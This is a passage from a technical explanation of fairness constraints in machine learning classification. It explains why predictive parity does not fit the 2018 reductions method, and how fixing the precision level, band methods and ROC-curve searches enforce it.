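The study uses six baselines: three ordinary learners (logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost), the 2018 algorithm, and two fairness methods for more than two labels. One of these two methods, Blackbox, extends Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. It performed so poorly that beating it is weak evidence that a method works well. On the crime data, it was right 20.7% of the time, less often than a rule that always guesses the most common label, and it widened the gap in true positive rates that it was meant to close.

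DEMV, which adjusts the data before training much as Kamiran and Calders did, is harder to beat. With logistic regression, at least one version of the extension beat it on both fairness and predictive quality in two thirds of the comparisons. But when Boubekraoui and colleagues used a single score for both, DEMV ranked above the demographic parity and combined versions and below only the equalized odds version. On the drug data, DEMV left a smaller gap in true positive rates than all three versions.

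DEMV did best with random forests, and the paper recommends it for them if the user is free to change the training data. For XGBoost, the paper recommends the extension because its versions more often offered a combination of fairness and predictive quality that no competitor beat. The paper's explanation, which it did not test, is that boosting responds smoothly to changing weights while random forests turn the changes into noise.

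The method was fast enough on data of this size. On a MacBook Pro, logistic regression took about 2 seconds to train. The demographic parity and equalized odds versions took about 10 seconds each, and the combined version took about 6. Prediction took no longer than with unconstrained logistic regression, since a mixture runs only one of its classifiers for each person. Speed would be a problem with a learner that needs hours for one training run.

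The inventors of the extension ran this test themselves, and two of the three had also helped to create DEMV, so it was not independent. Even independent tests could not produce a general ranking of methods, because what counts as bias depends so much on the setting, according to *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard information sheet for fairness methods. Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods over 15 years, but they often compare new ones only with a small, established set, mostly from 2016 to 2019. The reduction dates from 2018, so beating it does not show how a new method compares with more recent ones.

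Defrance and colleagues also point out that methods designed for yes-or-no decisions do worse at producing scores. The reduction is such a method, and its sharp drop in AUC on the Alabama income data is consistent with this. It will therefore rank lower in a benchmark based on AUC than in one based on accuracy.

### What the software can enforce

Fairlearn's guide to the reduction lists five constraints for yes-or-no classifiers:

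- demographic parity
- equal true positive rates
- equal false positive rates
- equalized odds, which combines the previous two
- equal error rates

The list does not include predictive parity. The library's version of the reduction also does not handle more than two labels, but the 2026 extension does. For numerical predictions, the library's version offers only a cap on each group's average loss.

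Users can limit the gaps as differences or as ratios. With a ratio of 0.8, each group's rate must be at least 80% of the overall rate, and the overall rate must be at least 80% of each group's. This is looser than the four-fifths rule, which compares each group with the highest one. For the lender with 200 applicants in one group and 400 in the other, a ratio of 0.8 would allow one group's selection rate to be as low as 70% of the other's. The ratio option doesn't constrain precision either, because it compares the same rates as the difference option.

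Users can also change the objective by weighting false positives and false negatives differently. A lender that loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan could weight each wrongly approved loan nine times as heavily as each wrongly rejected one during training.

AIF360's version wraps Fairlearn's class, so it uses the same training procedure. By default, though, AIF360 drops the protected attribute from the features, whereas Agarwal and colleagues kept it in. This difference matters when comparing AIF360 results with those in the 2018 paper.

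Predictive parity does not fit Fairlearn's interface for custom constraints. Fairlearn represents each constraint as an object with two main functions. The first measures how far a classifier violates the constraint, and it could easily compute a gap in precision. The second must compute the weights for the next round of training from the Lagrange multipliers alone, but for precision those weights would depend on the classifier that round will train.

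## Why predictive parity does not fit

Agarwal and colleagues exclude predictive parity in half a sentence. Their constraints cannot express it, or a related criterion called calibration, because the people being averaged over would change with the classifier. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the same reason in a remark on the method. Neither paper explains that nearly all of the method would break without the condition on events.

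### An average over the wrong people

A group's precision is an average of labels over the people the classifier selects:

$$\mathrm{PPV}_a(h)=\mathbb E\big[\,Y\mid h(X)=1,\ A=a\,\big].$$

The method allows the averaged quantity to depend on the classifier but requires the event to stay fixed. Precision does not meet this requirement because it averages the true label, which is fixed, over the event "selected", which depends on the classifier.

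Rewriting precision in terms of permitted moments is easy enough. If p is the group's base rate, then

$$\mathrm{PPV}_a=\frac{p\cdot TPR}{p\cdot TPR+(1-p)\cdot FPR}.$$

For group 1 of the lender with 600 applicants, precision is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. The reduction can handle the true and false positive rates because each is conditioned on an event that does not depend on the classifier. Precision is linear-fractional, since it divides one sum by another and both depend on the classifier. A row of the matrix M cannot express that ratio because it can only add moments with fixed weights.

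Perhaps a cleverer choice of moments and weights could still capture predictive parity. A small example shows that none can.

### Two fair classifiers, one unfair mixture

Suppose two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, both satisfy predictive parity, and a coin toss decides which of them judges each person.

| | Selected in group A (correct) | Selected in group B (correct) | Precision in A | Precision in B |
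|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 10 (9) | 40 (36) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| f₂ | 40 (20) | 10 (5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even mixture, on average | 25 (14.5) | 25 (20.5) | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The mixture's precision is 24 percentage points lower in group A than in group B. In each group, its precision is a weighted average of f₁'s 0.90 and f₂'s 0.50, and the weights depend on how many people each classifier selects there. In group A, f₂ selects most of the people (20 of the 25, on average), so the mixture's precision is close to 0.50, whereas f₁ selects most of them in group B.

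If two classifiers satisfy a linear constraint $M\mu\le c$, so does every mixture of them, because each moment of the mixture is the weighted average of their moments, with the mixture's weights. The set of mixtures that satisfy the constraint is therefore convex. Since the set of mixtures with equal precision contains f₁ and f₂ but not their even mixture, no choice of M, μ and c describes it.

The lender could instead toss the coin once and use the chosen classifier for everybody. Precision would then be equal in the two groups whichever way the coin fell. But if the lender tossed again every month, precision in its pooled records would approach 0.58 for one group and 0.82 for the other, and an auditor who checked a year of loans would find a large gap.

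Mixing two classifiers preserves predictive parity in two special cases. If the ratio of people selected from A to people selected from B is the same for both classifiers, the weights in the two groups agree. If both classifiers have the same precision, say 0.75, so does any mixture of them, which is why fixing the precision level in advance restores linearity.

### The game settles on the wrong answer

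The algorithm's convergence proof begins by replacing the Lagrangian of the average mixture with the average of its members' Lagrangians. This step already fails for f₁ and f₂. If the learner alternated between them, the precision gap would be zero in every round, so the opponent would never raise a multiplier, even though the mixture would have a gap of 0.24.

A saddle point may also not exist. Agarwal and colleagues rely on a theorem that the learner can achieve the same total whether it commits to a mixture first or responds to multipliers that the opponent has already announced. Their argument requires the Lagrangian to be linear in the mixture. Without linearity, the learner can do better by moving second. An example uses two other classifiers and a data set where 100 people have positive labels.

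| | Selected in A (correct) | Selected in B (correct) | Precision in A | Precision in B | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₃ | 40 (34) | 10 (6) | 0.85 | 0.60 | 70 |
| f₄ | 10 (5) | 40 (30) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 80 |
| Half f₃, half f₄ | 25 (19.5) | 25 (18) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 75 |
| One third f₃, two thirds f₄ | 20 (14.7) | 30 (22) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76.7 |

Only the last mixture satisfies predictive parity. If the learner commits first and the cap on the multipliers is high enough, it must choose that mixture, because the opponent can heavily penalize any gap. Its total is then 76.7.

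If the opponent commits first, it chooses a penalty λ for each unit by which precision in A exceeds precision in B. (A negative λ penalizes a gap in the other direction.) The total is 70 + 0.25λ for f₃ and 80 − 0.25λ for f₄. These average 75 for every λ, so the learner can always reply with a classifier whose total is at most 75. The two guarantees therefore differ by at least 1.7 mistakes, so there is no saddle point for the algorithm to find.

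On this pair, the algorithm would raise λ by some amount whenever the learner picked f₃ and lower it by the same amount whenever it picked f₄. The value of λ would hover around 20, where the two classifiers tie at 75, and the learner would use each about half the time. The recorded gaps, +0.25 and −0.25, would cancel out, but the mixture would have a precision of 0.78 in one group and 0.72 in the other. A stopping test that measured the mixture's precision would detect this difference, but more rounds would not remove it, because the updates respond only to individual classifiers.

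Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta (2019) faced the same obstacle with a more flexible game in *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium*. They add a third player, who chooses stand-ins for the classifier's rates so that the other two players never deal with the non-linear part directly. They prove convergence for constraints that are convex functions of the rates, but for predictive parity they offer only heuristics and warn that the three-player version may not find an equilibrium.

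Predictive parity compares two ratios, which makes it harder to optimize than a single ratio such as the F-measure, a score used in text retrieval that combines precision with the true positive rate. The F-measure is pseudo-convex in the form that algorithms minimize, so an optimizer that reaches a flat point has found the best value. Many methods exploit this property, as Narasimhan and colleagues note, but the difference between two ratios lacks it.

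### One person's cost depends on everybody else

So far the learner has been choosing between two classifiers with known precision. The real algorithm has to search a whole family of classifiers using a pair of costs for each training example, and those costs can't be defined under predictive parity.

When the lender approves one more person in group 1, that group's selection rate always rises by 1/200, but the effect on precision varies. With 80 approvals, of which 60 are good, approving one more future defaulter lowers precision from 0.750 to 0.741. With only 8 approvals, of which 6 are good, the same decision lowers it from 0.750 to 0.667, a drop nine times as large. The cost of approving somebody therefore depends on how many other people the classifier approves, but the learner needs the costs to choose the classifier.

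Multiplying out the fractions removes the division but not the problem. Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, write a large number of fairness criteria as functions of the entries in the groups' confusion tables. Demographic parity and equalized odds come out linear. Predictive parity becomes

$$TP_1\cdot FP_2-TP_2\cdot FP_1=0,$$

which is quadratic. The same trick works for selection rates because there it only multiplies the counts by group sizes, which are constants. Here it multiplies one count that depends on the classifier by another.

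If the lender approves one more future defaulter in group 2, the left-hand side rises by $TP_1$, the number of good borrowers approved in group 1. That number is 60 under the original rule and 30 under the stricter rule that approves 40 people in group 1. If the learner returned the stricter rule, this person's cost, calculated for the original rule, would therefore be twice what it should be.

The expression can also be written as a sum over pairs of people, one from each group:

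$$TP_1\cdot FP_2-TP_2\cdot FP_1=\sum_{i\in\text{group 1}}\ \sum_{j\in\text{group 2}}h(X_i)\,h(X_j)\,(Y_i-Y_j).$$

A pair counts only if the lender approves both people and exactly one of them would repay. With 200 applicants in one group and 400 in the other, there are 80,000 pairs. A cost-sensitive learner accepts only two numbers for each of the 600 people, so it cannot represent a cost that applies only when it approves both people in a pair.

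Training a model directly with a penalty for unequal precision avoids the need for such a learner, but it is unreliable. Zeng and colleagues point out that the penalty is highly non-convex in the model's parameters, even when the classifier and the ordinary training loss are both convex in them. An optimizer can therefore stop at a poor solution. Zeng and colleagues instead adjusted the cut-offs of a trained model.

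### Small selections look precise by luck

The guarantee about new data also needs fixed events. To bound the sampling error of a moment, Agarwal and colleagues take the $n_j$ training examples in the event $\mathcal E_j$, which behave like independent draws from one distribution. A standard result then bounds the error for all classifiers in the family at once. Precision has no such fixed set of examples, because each classifier selects its own set of people, and some of those sets are tiny.

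Suppose half of a group have positive labels, and the family contains 1,000 classifiers that each select five members of the group at random. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of picking only positives, so about 31 of them will have perfect precision on the training data. On new data their precision will be about 0.5. An algorithm that searches the family for classifiers with a particular precision is quite likely to find these.

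With ordinary sample sizes, the effect is smaller but still matters. If a lender approves 80 borrowers in a group and 75% of them repay, the usual 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way. With 8 approved borrowers, it would be about 30 points.

A minimum selection rate limits the damage. Let a be the share of the group who are both selected and positive, and b the share who are selected, so that precision is a/b. If the sample estimates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are each within w of the truth, then

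$$\left|\frac{\hat a}{\hat b}-\frac ab\right|\le\frac{2w}{\hat b}.$$

With w = 0.02, precision is within 0.2 of its true value for a classifier that selects 20% of the group. For a classifier that selects 2%, the bound is 2, which is useless because precision is always between 0 and 1.

If a classifier selects nobody in a group, its precision there is 0/0, which is undefined. Researchers who enforce predictive parity have to add a condition that rules this out. Jiang and Dobriban require the selection rate in each group to be at least a small positive number, and Zeng and colleagues never set a cut-off above the highest score in the group. The multiplied-out equation does not rule it out, because if the lender rejects everyone in group 1, $TP_1$ and $FP_1$ are both zero and the equation holds exactly. An algorithm that enforced only the equation could therefore satisfy it by rejecting everyone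 in a group.

Demographic parity and equalized odds have no gap of this kind. Rejecting everybody satisfies both, and so does accepting everybody. The reduction's bound on fairness violations assumes that some mixture of classifiers satisfies the constraints, which is true if the family contains either of these useless classifiers. Neither helps with predictive parity. Accepting everybody gives each group a precision equal to its base rate, which for the lender is 0.50 in one group and 0.25 in the other.

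### Calibration

Calibration fails the condition on events in the same way. It requires, for example, that 70% of the people in a group who receive a score of 0.7 have positive labels. The event is "received a score of 0.7", and a different model gives that score to different people.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless list calibration as linear and predictive parity as quadratic, which seems odd given that calibration is the more demanding of the two. The explanation is in how they define it for a yes-or-no classifier. They attach a score $v_1$ to a positive prediction and a score $v_0$ to a negative one, and require

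$$TP=v_1(TP+FP),\qquad FN=v_0(FN+TN)$$

in each group. The two scores are constants that do not depend on the confusion table, so both equations are linear in its entries. Agarwal and colleagues consider calibration without preset scores, and then they are right to exclude it. Predictive parity also leaves the common level open. It requires the groups' precision to match, at whatever value the classifier happens to reach.

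The lender meets only one of the two criteria. With $v_1=0.75$, it satisfies the first equation in both groups. But no single $v_0$ satisfies the second, because 33% of the people it rejects in group 1 would have repaid, compared with 12.5% in group 2.

### The four-fifths rule and other ratios

A constraint can contain a ratio and still be linear. One example is the four-fifths rule, with its floor of 80% of the highest group's selection rate. For two groups with selection rates μ₁ and μ₂, it is

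$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0.8\\0.8&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\mu_1\\\mu_2\end{pmatrix}\le\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The lender's rates of 0.40 and 0.20 satisfy the first row and violate the second, where 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12. The group with the highest rate depends on the classifier, but this is not a problem because there is one row for every ordered pair of groups. Ten groups need 90 rows, which the algorithm can handle.

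*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) has a similar example, which limits mistakes instead of setting a minimum for selection. Each of three groups may have a false negative rate of at most 110% of the overall rate. The denominators of these rates are the shares of people with positive labels. The paper treats them as constants known in advance, so this constraint is linear too.

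The denominators are the shares of people with positive labels. The paper treats them as constants known in advance, so this constraint is linear too.

What matters is whether the classifier can change the number that each group's figure is divided by:

| Criterion | Each group's figure is divided by | Can the classifier change it? | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | People in the group | No | Yes |
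| False negative rate at most 110% of the overall rate | People with positive labels | No | Yes |
| Predictive parity | People selected | Yes | No |
| Equal false omission rates | People rejected | Yes | No |
| Treatment equality | False positives | Yes | No |

The false omission rate is the share of rejected people who have positive labels, 33% and 12.5% for the lender's two groups. (Its name varies. Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, call equality of these rates "predictive equality", a term that Kim and colleagues use for equal false positive rates.)

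Predictive parity remains nonlinear even when loosened to an 80% rule. Celis and colleagues note that such a constraint may be non-convex, and f₁ and f₂ are an example. Each has equal precision in the two groups, but in their even mixture the lower precision is only 71% of the higher.

### Treatment equality

The last row of the table contradicts Agarwal and colleagues, who list treatment equality among the criteria their method covers. They cite *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017), which defines treatment equality as having the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in every group. The lender satisfies this definition because in each group it rejects 40 people who would repay and approves 20 who would default, a ratio of 2.

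Treatment equality requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same in each group. Both numbers depend on the classifier, so mixing two classifiers that satisfy treatment equality can produce one that does not. Suppose one classifier makes 20 false negatives and 20 false positives in each group, a ratio of 1. Another makes 24 false negatives and 6 false positives in group A, and 60 and 15 in group B, a ratio of 4 in both groups. Using each classifier half the time gives an average of 22 false negatives and 13 false positives in group A, a ratio of 1.7, but 40 and 17.5 in group B, a ratio of 2.3.

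Treatment equality can be expressed as a probability as long as each group has some errors, although Defrance and De Bie write that it cannot. Two groups have the same ratio of false negatives to false positives exactly when false negatives make up the same share of their errors, and that share is the probability of a positive label given that the classifier is wrong. The problem is that the event "the classifier is wrong" depends on the classifier.

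The listing would be correct if treatment equality meant equal error rates. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) comes close to this reading. It gives the ratio as the definition but then says that the criterion agrees exactly with separation, the family of criteria that includes equalized odds. An example from Berk and colleagues shows that the two differ. A hypothetical algorithm predicts who will fail on parole, and failure counts as the positive label:

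| | False negatives | False positives | False negative rate | False positive rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Men | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 500 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Men, after tuning | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 500 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |

The algorithm satisfies equalized odds and violates treatment equality before tuning, and does the reverse afterward. Agarwal and colleagues also list equal error rates separately, so this reading would make treatment equality a duplicate.

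A more plausible reading fixes the ratio in advance. If someone decides that every group should have r false negatives for each false positive, the constraint for group a becomes

$$\mathbb E\big[Y(1-h(X))\mid A=a\big]-r\,\mathbb E\big[(1-Y)\,h(X)\mid A=a\big]=0.$$

Both averages are taken over the whole group, so this is an ordinary linear constraint. It has some support in the criminal justice literature, where the ratio often reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) describes the relative weight of the two errors as a policy choice that stakeholders make and then build into the algorithm.

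But training with the same error costs for both groups does not guarantee the same ratio of false positives to false negatives in each. Suppose both kinds of error cost the same, and everyone in the first group has a 0.4 chance of a positive label while everyone in the second has a 0.6 chance. The best classifier rejects the whole first group and accepts the whole second, so its errors are all false negatives in the first group and all false positives in the second. Training would still need a separate constraint on the ratio.

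Berk and colleagues do not fix the ratio in their definition, and neither does their 2021 version, according to the passage quoted in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025). The listing is therefore a mistake under the definition that Agarwal and colleagues cite. The mistake affects none of their theorems or experiments, and Fairlearn does not offer treatment equality as a constraint.

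## Enforcing predictive parity by fixing the precision level

Predictive parity requires all groups to have the same precision but doesn't fix its level. If a lender decides in advance that three quarters of the approved borrowers in each group must repay, the constraint becomes linear and the 2018 algorithm can enforce it. The lender then has to run the algorithm at many precision levels to find the best one.

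### A linear constraint for each level

Let t be the common precision level. A group's precision is the share of its members who are both selected and positive, divided by the share who are selected. Setting that ratio equal to t and multiplying by the denominator gives

$$\mathbb E[hY\mid A=a]-t\,\mathbb E[h\mid A=a]=0,$$

where h is short for h(X). Both averages run over the whole group, which no classifier can change, so they are conditional moments of the kind Agarwal and colleagues allow. Their weights are 1 and −t, and t is now a constant. For the lender with 600 applicants,

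$$M\mu(h)=\begin{pmatrix}1&-t&0&0\\-1&t&0&0\\0&0&1&-t\\0&0&-1&t\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.30\\0.40\\0.15\\0.20\end{pmatrix}.$$

At t = 0.75, all four rows are zero because precision is 0.75 in both groups. At t = 0.80, they are −0.02, 0.02, −0.01 and 0.01, so the lender violates the second and fourth rows, which require higher precision. Each row compares one group's precision with t, not with another group's, so two inequalities per group are enough for any number of groups.

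Fixing the precision level also restores the saddle point. In the earlier example of f₃ and f₄, the only fair mixture used f₃ a third of the time and made 76.7 mistakes, but an opponent who first committed to a penalty on the precision gap could guarantee no more than 75. The mixture's precision is 11/15, or about 0.733. At that level, f₃ has 4.67 more correct selections in group A than it needs, and f₄ has 2.33 too few. Suppose the opponent adds 10/7 of a mistake for each surplus correct selection in group A and subtracts the same amount for each missing one. The totals are then 70 + 6.67 for f₃ and 80 − 3.33 for f₄. Both equal 76.7, so the opponent can now guarantee as many mistakes as the fair mixture makes.

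### The costs at a given level

Each group has two Lagrange multipliers, one for precision above t and one for precision below it. Let $\lambda_a$ be the first minus the second, and let $\delta_a=\lambda_a/p_a$, where $p_a$ is the group's share of the data. The costs for person i in group a are then

$$C_i^0=\mathbf 1\{Y_i\ne0\},\qquad C_i^1=\mathbf 1\{Y_i\ne1\}+\delta_a\,(Y_i-t).$$

A positive $\delta_a$ raises the penalty for approving a good borrower by $\delta_a(1-t)$ and lowers the penalty for approving a future defaulter by $\delta_a t$, which lowers the group's precision. A negative $\delta_a$ does the opposite. The adjustment depends on both group and label, whereas under demographic parity it is the same for everyone in a group.

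Take a second lender, with 200 applicants in each of two groups, that can sort them only into broad bands:

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 100 |

Without a constraint, this lender approves everyone whose chance exceeds one half. Precision is 0.90 in group A and 0.70 in group B, and the expected number of wrong decisions is 80 out of 400. To bring both groups to t = 0.80, the multipliers have to lower precision in A and raise it in B, and $\delta_A=1$ and $\delta_B=-1$ turn out to do this:

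| Group | True label | Cost of predicting 0 | Cost of predicting 1 | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The break-even probability is $(1-\delta_at)/(2-\delta_a)$ as long as no label flips. It falls to 0.2 in group A and rises to 0.6 in group B, so approving A's 0.2 band or B's 0.6 band does not change the value of the learner's objective. A mixture can therefore approve any share of either band. Approving a sixth of A's 0.2 band and none of B's 0.6 band gives both groups a precision of exactly 0.80.

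These weights depend only on the multipliers and t, so they can be computed before the next classifier is trained, as Fairlearn's interface for custom constraints requires. A user could therefore write predictive parity at a given precision level as a custom constraint without changing the training code.

### Searching over the level

The user still has to choose t. For the second lender, the best mixtures at several levels are:

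| Level t | Approved in A, on average | Approved in B, on average | Wrong decisions out of 400, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 175.0 | 125.0 | 140.0 |
| 0.70 | 140.0 | 100.0 | 104.0 |
| 0.71 | 137.3 | 90.9 | 104.2 |
| 0.75 | 127.3 | 66.7 | 103.0 |
| 0.80 | 116.7 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.90 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 120.0 |

Changing the decision about a person whose chance of repaying is η adds |2η − 1| expected mistakes, so approving someone from the 0.2 band adds 0.6 and rejecting someone from the 0.6 band adds 0.2. Celis and colleagues express the total increase in error from their fairness constraints as an average of |2η − 1| over the people whose decisions change.

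The best precision level is 0.80, but a search that starts at 0.70 and moves only while the results improve would never reach it, because both 0.69 and 0.71 give worse results. Fixing the precision level confines the non-convexity of predictive parity to this single number, which is easy to search exhaustively.

At a precision level of 0.90, the lender can satisfy the equation only by rejecting all of group B, because nobody in that group has more than a 0.8 chance of repaying. In this example, the solution at 0.80 is better than this useless one, but the reverse might be true on other data. Requiring a minimum selection rate, $\mathbb E[h\mid A=a]\ge r$, rules out the useless solution. This constraint is also linear, so the 2018 algorithm can enforce it too.

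Searching 100 precision levels requires 100 runs of the algorithm and, at 50 rounds per run, at least 5,000 calls to the learner. Boubekraoui and colleagues timed a run with logistic regression at about 10 seconds on small data sets, so the search would take roughly 17 minutes on those. With a learner that needs an hour per call, it would take more than half a year on one machine, though the levels can run in parallel.

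Trying many precision levels does not add to the sampling error in the constraints, because every level uses the same two averages per group. The bounds of Agarwal and colleagues already cover those averages for every classifier in the family at once.

### Small selections loosen the guarantee

The left-hand side of the constraint is not the precision error itself. It equals the group's selection rate times the difference between its precision and t. If the algorithm keeps it within a slack of c, then

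$$|\mathrm{PPV}_a-t|\le\frac{c}{\text{selection rate of group }a}.$$

With c = 0.01, precision can differ from t by up to 0.025 in a group with a 40% selection rate and by up to 0.2 in a group with a 5% selection rate. If t = 0.75 and two groups both have 5% selection rates, one could have a precision of 0.95 and the other 0.55, and every constraint would still hold.

Part of this is easy to fix. Instead of allowing a slack around zero, the user can require precision to lie between t − s and t + s:

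$$\mathbb E[h\,(Y-t+s)\mid A=a]\ge0,\qquad \mathbb E[h\,(Y-t-s)\mid A=a]\le0.$$

Both inequalities are linear, and together they limit the precision error to s at any positive selection rate. But the algorithm satisfies them only approximately. At Fairlearn's default setting, its cap on the multipliers allows a violation of about 0.01, which can add up to 0.01 divided by the group's selection rate to the precision error. For a group with a 5% selection rate, that is 0.2. Reducing it to 0.02 would require a cap ten times as high, which would raise the theorem's limit on the number of rounds a hundredfold. The actual violation is often far below the bound, so a user should compute each group's precision directly.

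Sampling error is a bigger problem. Under the explicit constants in the 2018 paper, guaranteeing precision to within 0.1 in a group with a 5% selection rate would require data on millions of people in that group, even for the simplest family of classifiers. Estimating the precision of one classifier chosen beforehand to within the same margin would require data on about 1,440 people, of whom 72 are selected. An organisation can therefore check a finished classifier on fresh data long before it has enough data for the theorem to be useful.

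### A theorem for bands of precision

Celis and colleagues developed the search into a general method. Their theory covers any group measure of the form

$$q_a(f)=\frac{\alpha_0+\sum_j\alpha_j\Pr[f=1\mid A=a,\mathcal A_j]}{\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j\Pr[f=1\mid A=a,\mathcal B_j]},$$

where f is the classifier and neither the coefficients nor the events $\mathcal A_j$ and $\mathcal B_j$ depend on it. This is the linear-fractional class. Precision belongs to it, and so do the false omission rate and the false discovery rate, which is 1 minus precision. Linear measures such as the selection rate are the special case where the denominator is 1.

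The fairness requirement is that the lowest group's value be at least τ times the highest group's, so τ = 1 means exact equality. The method replaces this comparison between groups with a series of fixed bands. For a chosen error ε, band i runs from (i − 1)ε to iε/τ, and the number of bands is τ/ε, rounded up. For each band, the method finds the most accurate classifier whose group values all lie inside it. It then keeps the most accurate of these classifiers. With τ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the method needs at most 90 runs.

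Suppose the best fair classifier has precision 0.685 in one group and 0.75 in the other, a ratio of 0.91. Band 69 runs from 0.68 to 0.69/0.9 ≈ 0.767, so it contains both values. The best classifier in that band is therefore at least as accurate as the best fair classifier, and so is the method's final choice. Any classifier that satisfies a band also nearly satisfies the original rule. In band 69, the worst case is 0.68 in one group and 0.767 in the other, and 0.68 ≈ 0.9 × 0.767 − 0.01. In general, the lowest group precision is at least τ times the highest, minus ε.

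The bands have to overlap for this to work. With separate bands of width 0.01, a fair classifier with precision 0.685 in one group and 0.75 in the other would not fit in any of them.

The same idea works for a limit on the difference in precision between groups. Keeping that difference within 0.05, with ε = 0.01, takes at most 95 bands. Enforcing several criteria at once takes many more runs, because the method has to try every combination of their bands. The number of runs grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-m}$ for m criteria. At τ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, two criteria take 8,100 runs and three take 729,000.

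### Relying on an estimated population

Inside each band, Celis and colleagues do not call a cost-sensitive learner. They compute the best classifier from a model of the population. For precision limits $\ell_a$ and $u_a$, the optimal rule approves an applicant with features x when

$$\Pr[Y{=}1\mid x]-\tfrac12+\sum_a\Big(\nu_a\big(\Pr[Y{=}1,A{=}a\mid x]-\ell_a\Pr[A{=}a\mid x]\big)+\zeta_a\big(u_a\Pr[A{=}a\mid x]-\Pr[Y{=}1,A{=}a\mid x]\big)\Big)>0.$$

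The multipliers $\nu_a$ and $\zeta_a$ penalize precision below and above the band. Solving a convex optimization problem gives their values, so each run is quick and cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. The rule can use the probability of each group given $x$ in place of the applicant's actual group.

This replaces the assumption of a perfect learner with the assumption that those probabilities are known. Nobody knows them, so Celis and colleagues first fit a distribution to the data and then optimize as if it were the true one. Their theorem for this version has two additional error terms. The classifier's error rate can exceed that of the comparison classifier by up to twice the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event). The fairness guarantee weakens by a further κ, which is twice the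 largest error in any group's estimated precision over all possible classifiers.

The condition "all possible classifiers" is demanding for precision because it includes classifiers that approve only applicants with a single rare combination of features. The precision of such a classifier in a group is those applicants' chance of repaying, so κ is at least twice the worst error in the estimated chance for any combination. The comparison classifier must also beat the τ-rule by κ, which is impossible when κ exceeds 1 − τ. With τ = 0.9, the accuracy guarantee is empty if the estimated chance of repaying is wrong by more than 0.05 for even one kind of applicant in one group.

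### How the band method performed

In their experiments, Celis and colleagues estimated the distribution with Gaussian naive Bayes, which assumes that the features are independent and normally distributed given the label. They split each data set five times into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and measured fairness as the ratio of the groups' false discovery rates.

On the Adult income data, the constraint made little difference. The ratio between men and women was 0.84 without it and 0.85 with it, and accuracy was 83% in both cases. On the German credit data, the method reached ratios of about 0.99, against about 0.85 for the best of the other methods. It did worse on COMPAS, reaching only about 0.80, while Hardt and colleagues' post-processing reached 0.98 even though it does not target false discovery rates. Celis and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result to the poor fit of the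 Gaussian model, which is consistent with their theorem.

Imposing demographic parity and equal false discovery rates together on Adult reduced accuracy to 44%, although predicting a low income for everyone would be right about three quarters of the time. The ratio of false discovery rates was 0.70, but the ratio of precisions was 0.34. For example, false discovery rates of 61% and 87%, which correspond to precisions of 39% and 13%, would give approximately these ratios. Equal false discovery rates and equal precisions are the same requirement, but a ratio of 0.7 in one can accompany a much larger disparity in the other. Anyone using ratios should therefore choose the measure that people will look at. When precision is high, the false discovery ratio is stricter. Precisions of 0.90 and 0.85 have a ratio of 0.94, while the corresponding false discovery rates of 0.10 and 0.15 have a ratio of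 0.67.

### Searching on ROC curves

Jiang and Dobriban start from a trained model that gives each person a score, and consider only the true and false positive rates that each group can achieve with it, instead of modelling the whole population. A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate as the cut-off varies. A classifier can reach any point on the line segment between two points on the curve by randomizing between their cut-offs, and can reach points below the curve by adding random decisions. The achievable points for each group form a convex region.

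On this plot, predictive parity at a fixed precision q appears as a straight line through the origin for each group. By Chouldechova's identity, a group's precision and base rate determine the ratio of its true positive rate to its false positive rate, so the slope of the line depends on the group's base rate. For the first lender at q = 0.75, the slope is 3 in group 1 and 9 in group 2, and the lender's original classifier lies on both lines. If precision may vary between 0.725 and 0.775, each line widens into a wedge, with slopes from 2.6 to 3.4 in group 1 and from 7.9 to 10.3 in group 2.

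A wedge is a pair of linear inequalities, so finding the most accurate combination of points is a small linear program whose unknowns are the weights on the corners of each group's region. To allow a precision gap of at most δ between any two groups, Jiang and Dobriban require each group's precision to be within δ/2 of a common centre q. They prove that solving the program for every q and keeping the best solution gives the optimum for the original pairwise constraint. In practice they try 1,000 evenly spaced values of q, so the answer is exact only up to the grid spacing.

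Linear criteria also have centres, but the program can solve for them because they are not multiplied by any other unknown in the inequalities. Adding demographic parity and equalized odds to predictive parity therefore needs no additional search. Adding a second ratio criterion, such as equal false omission rates, does need one, and the method then tries 100 × 100 pairs of centres.

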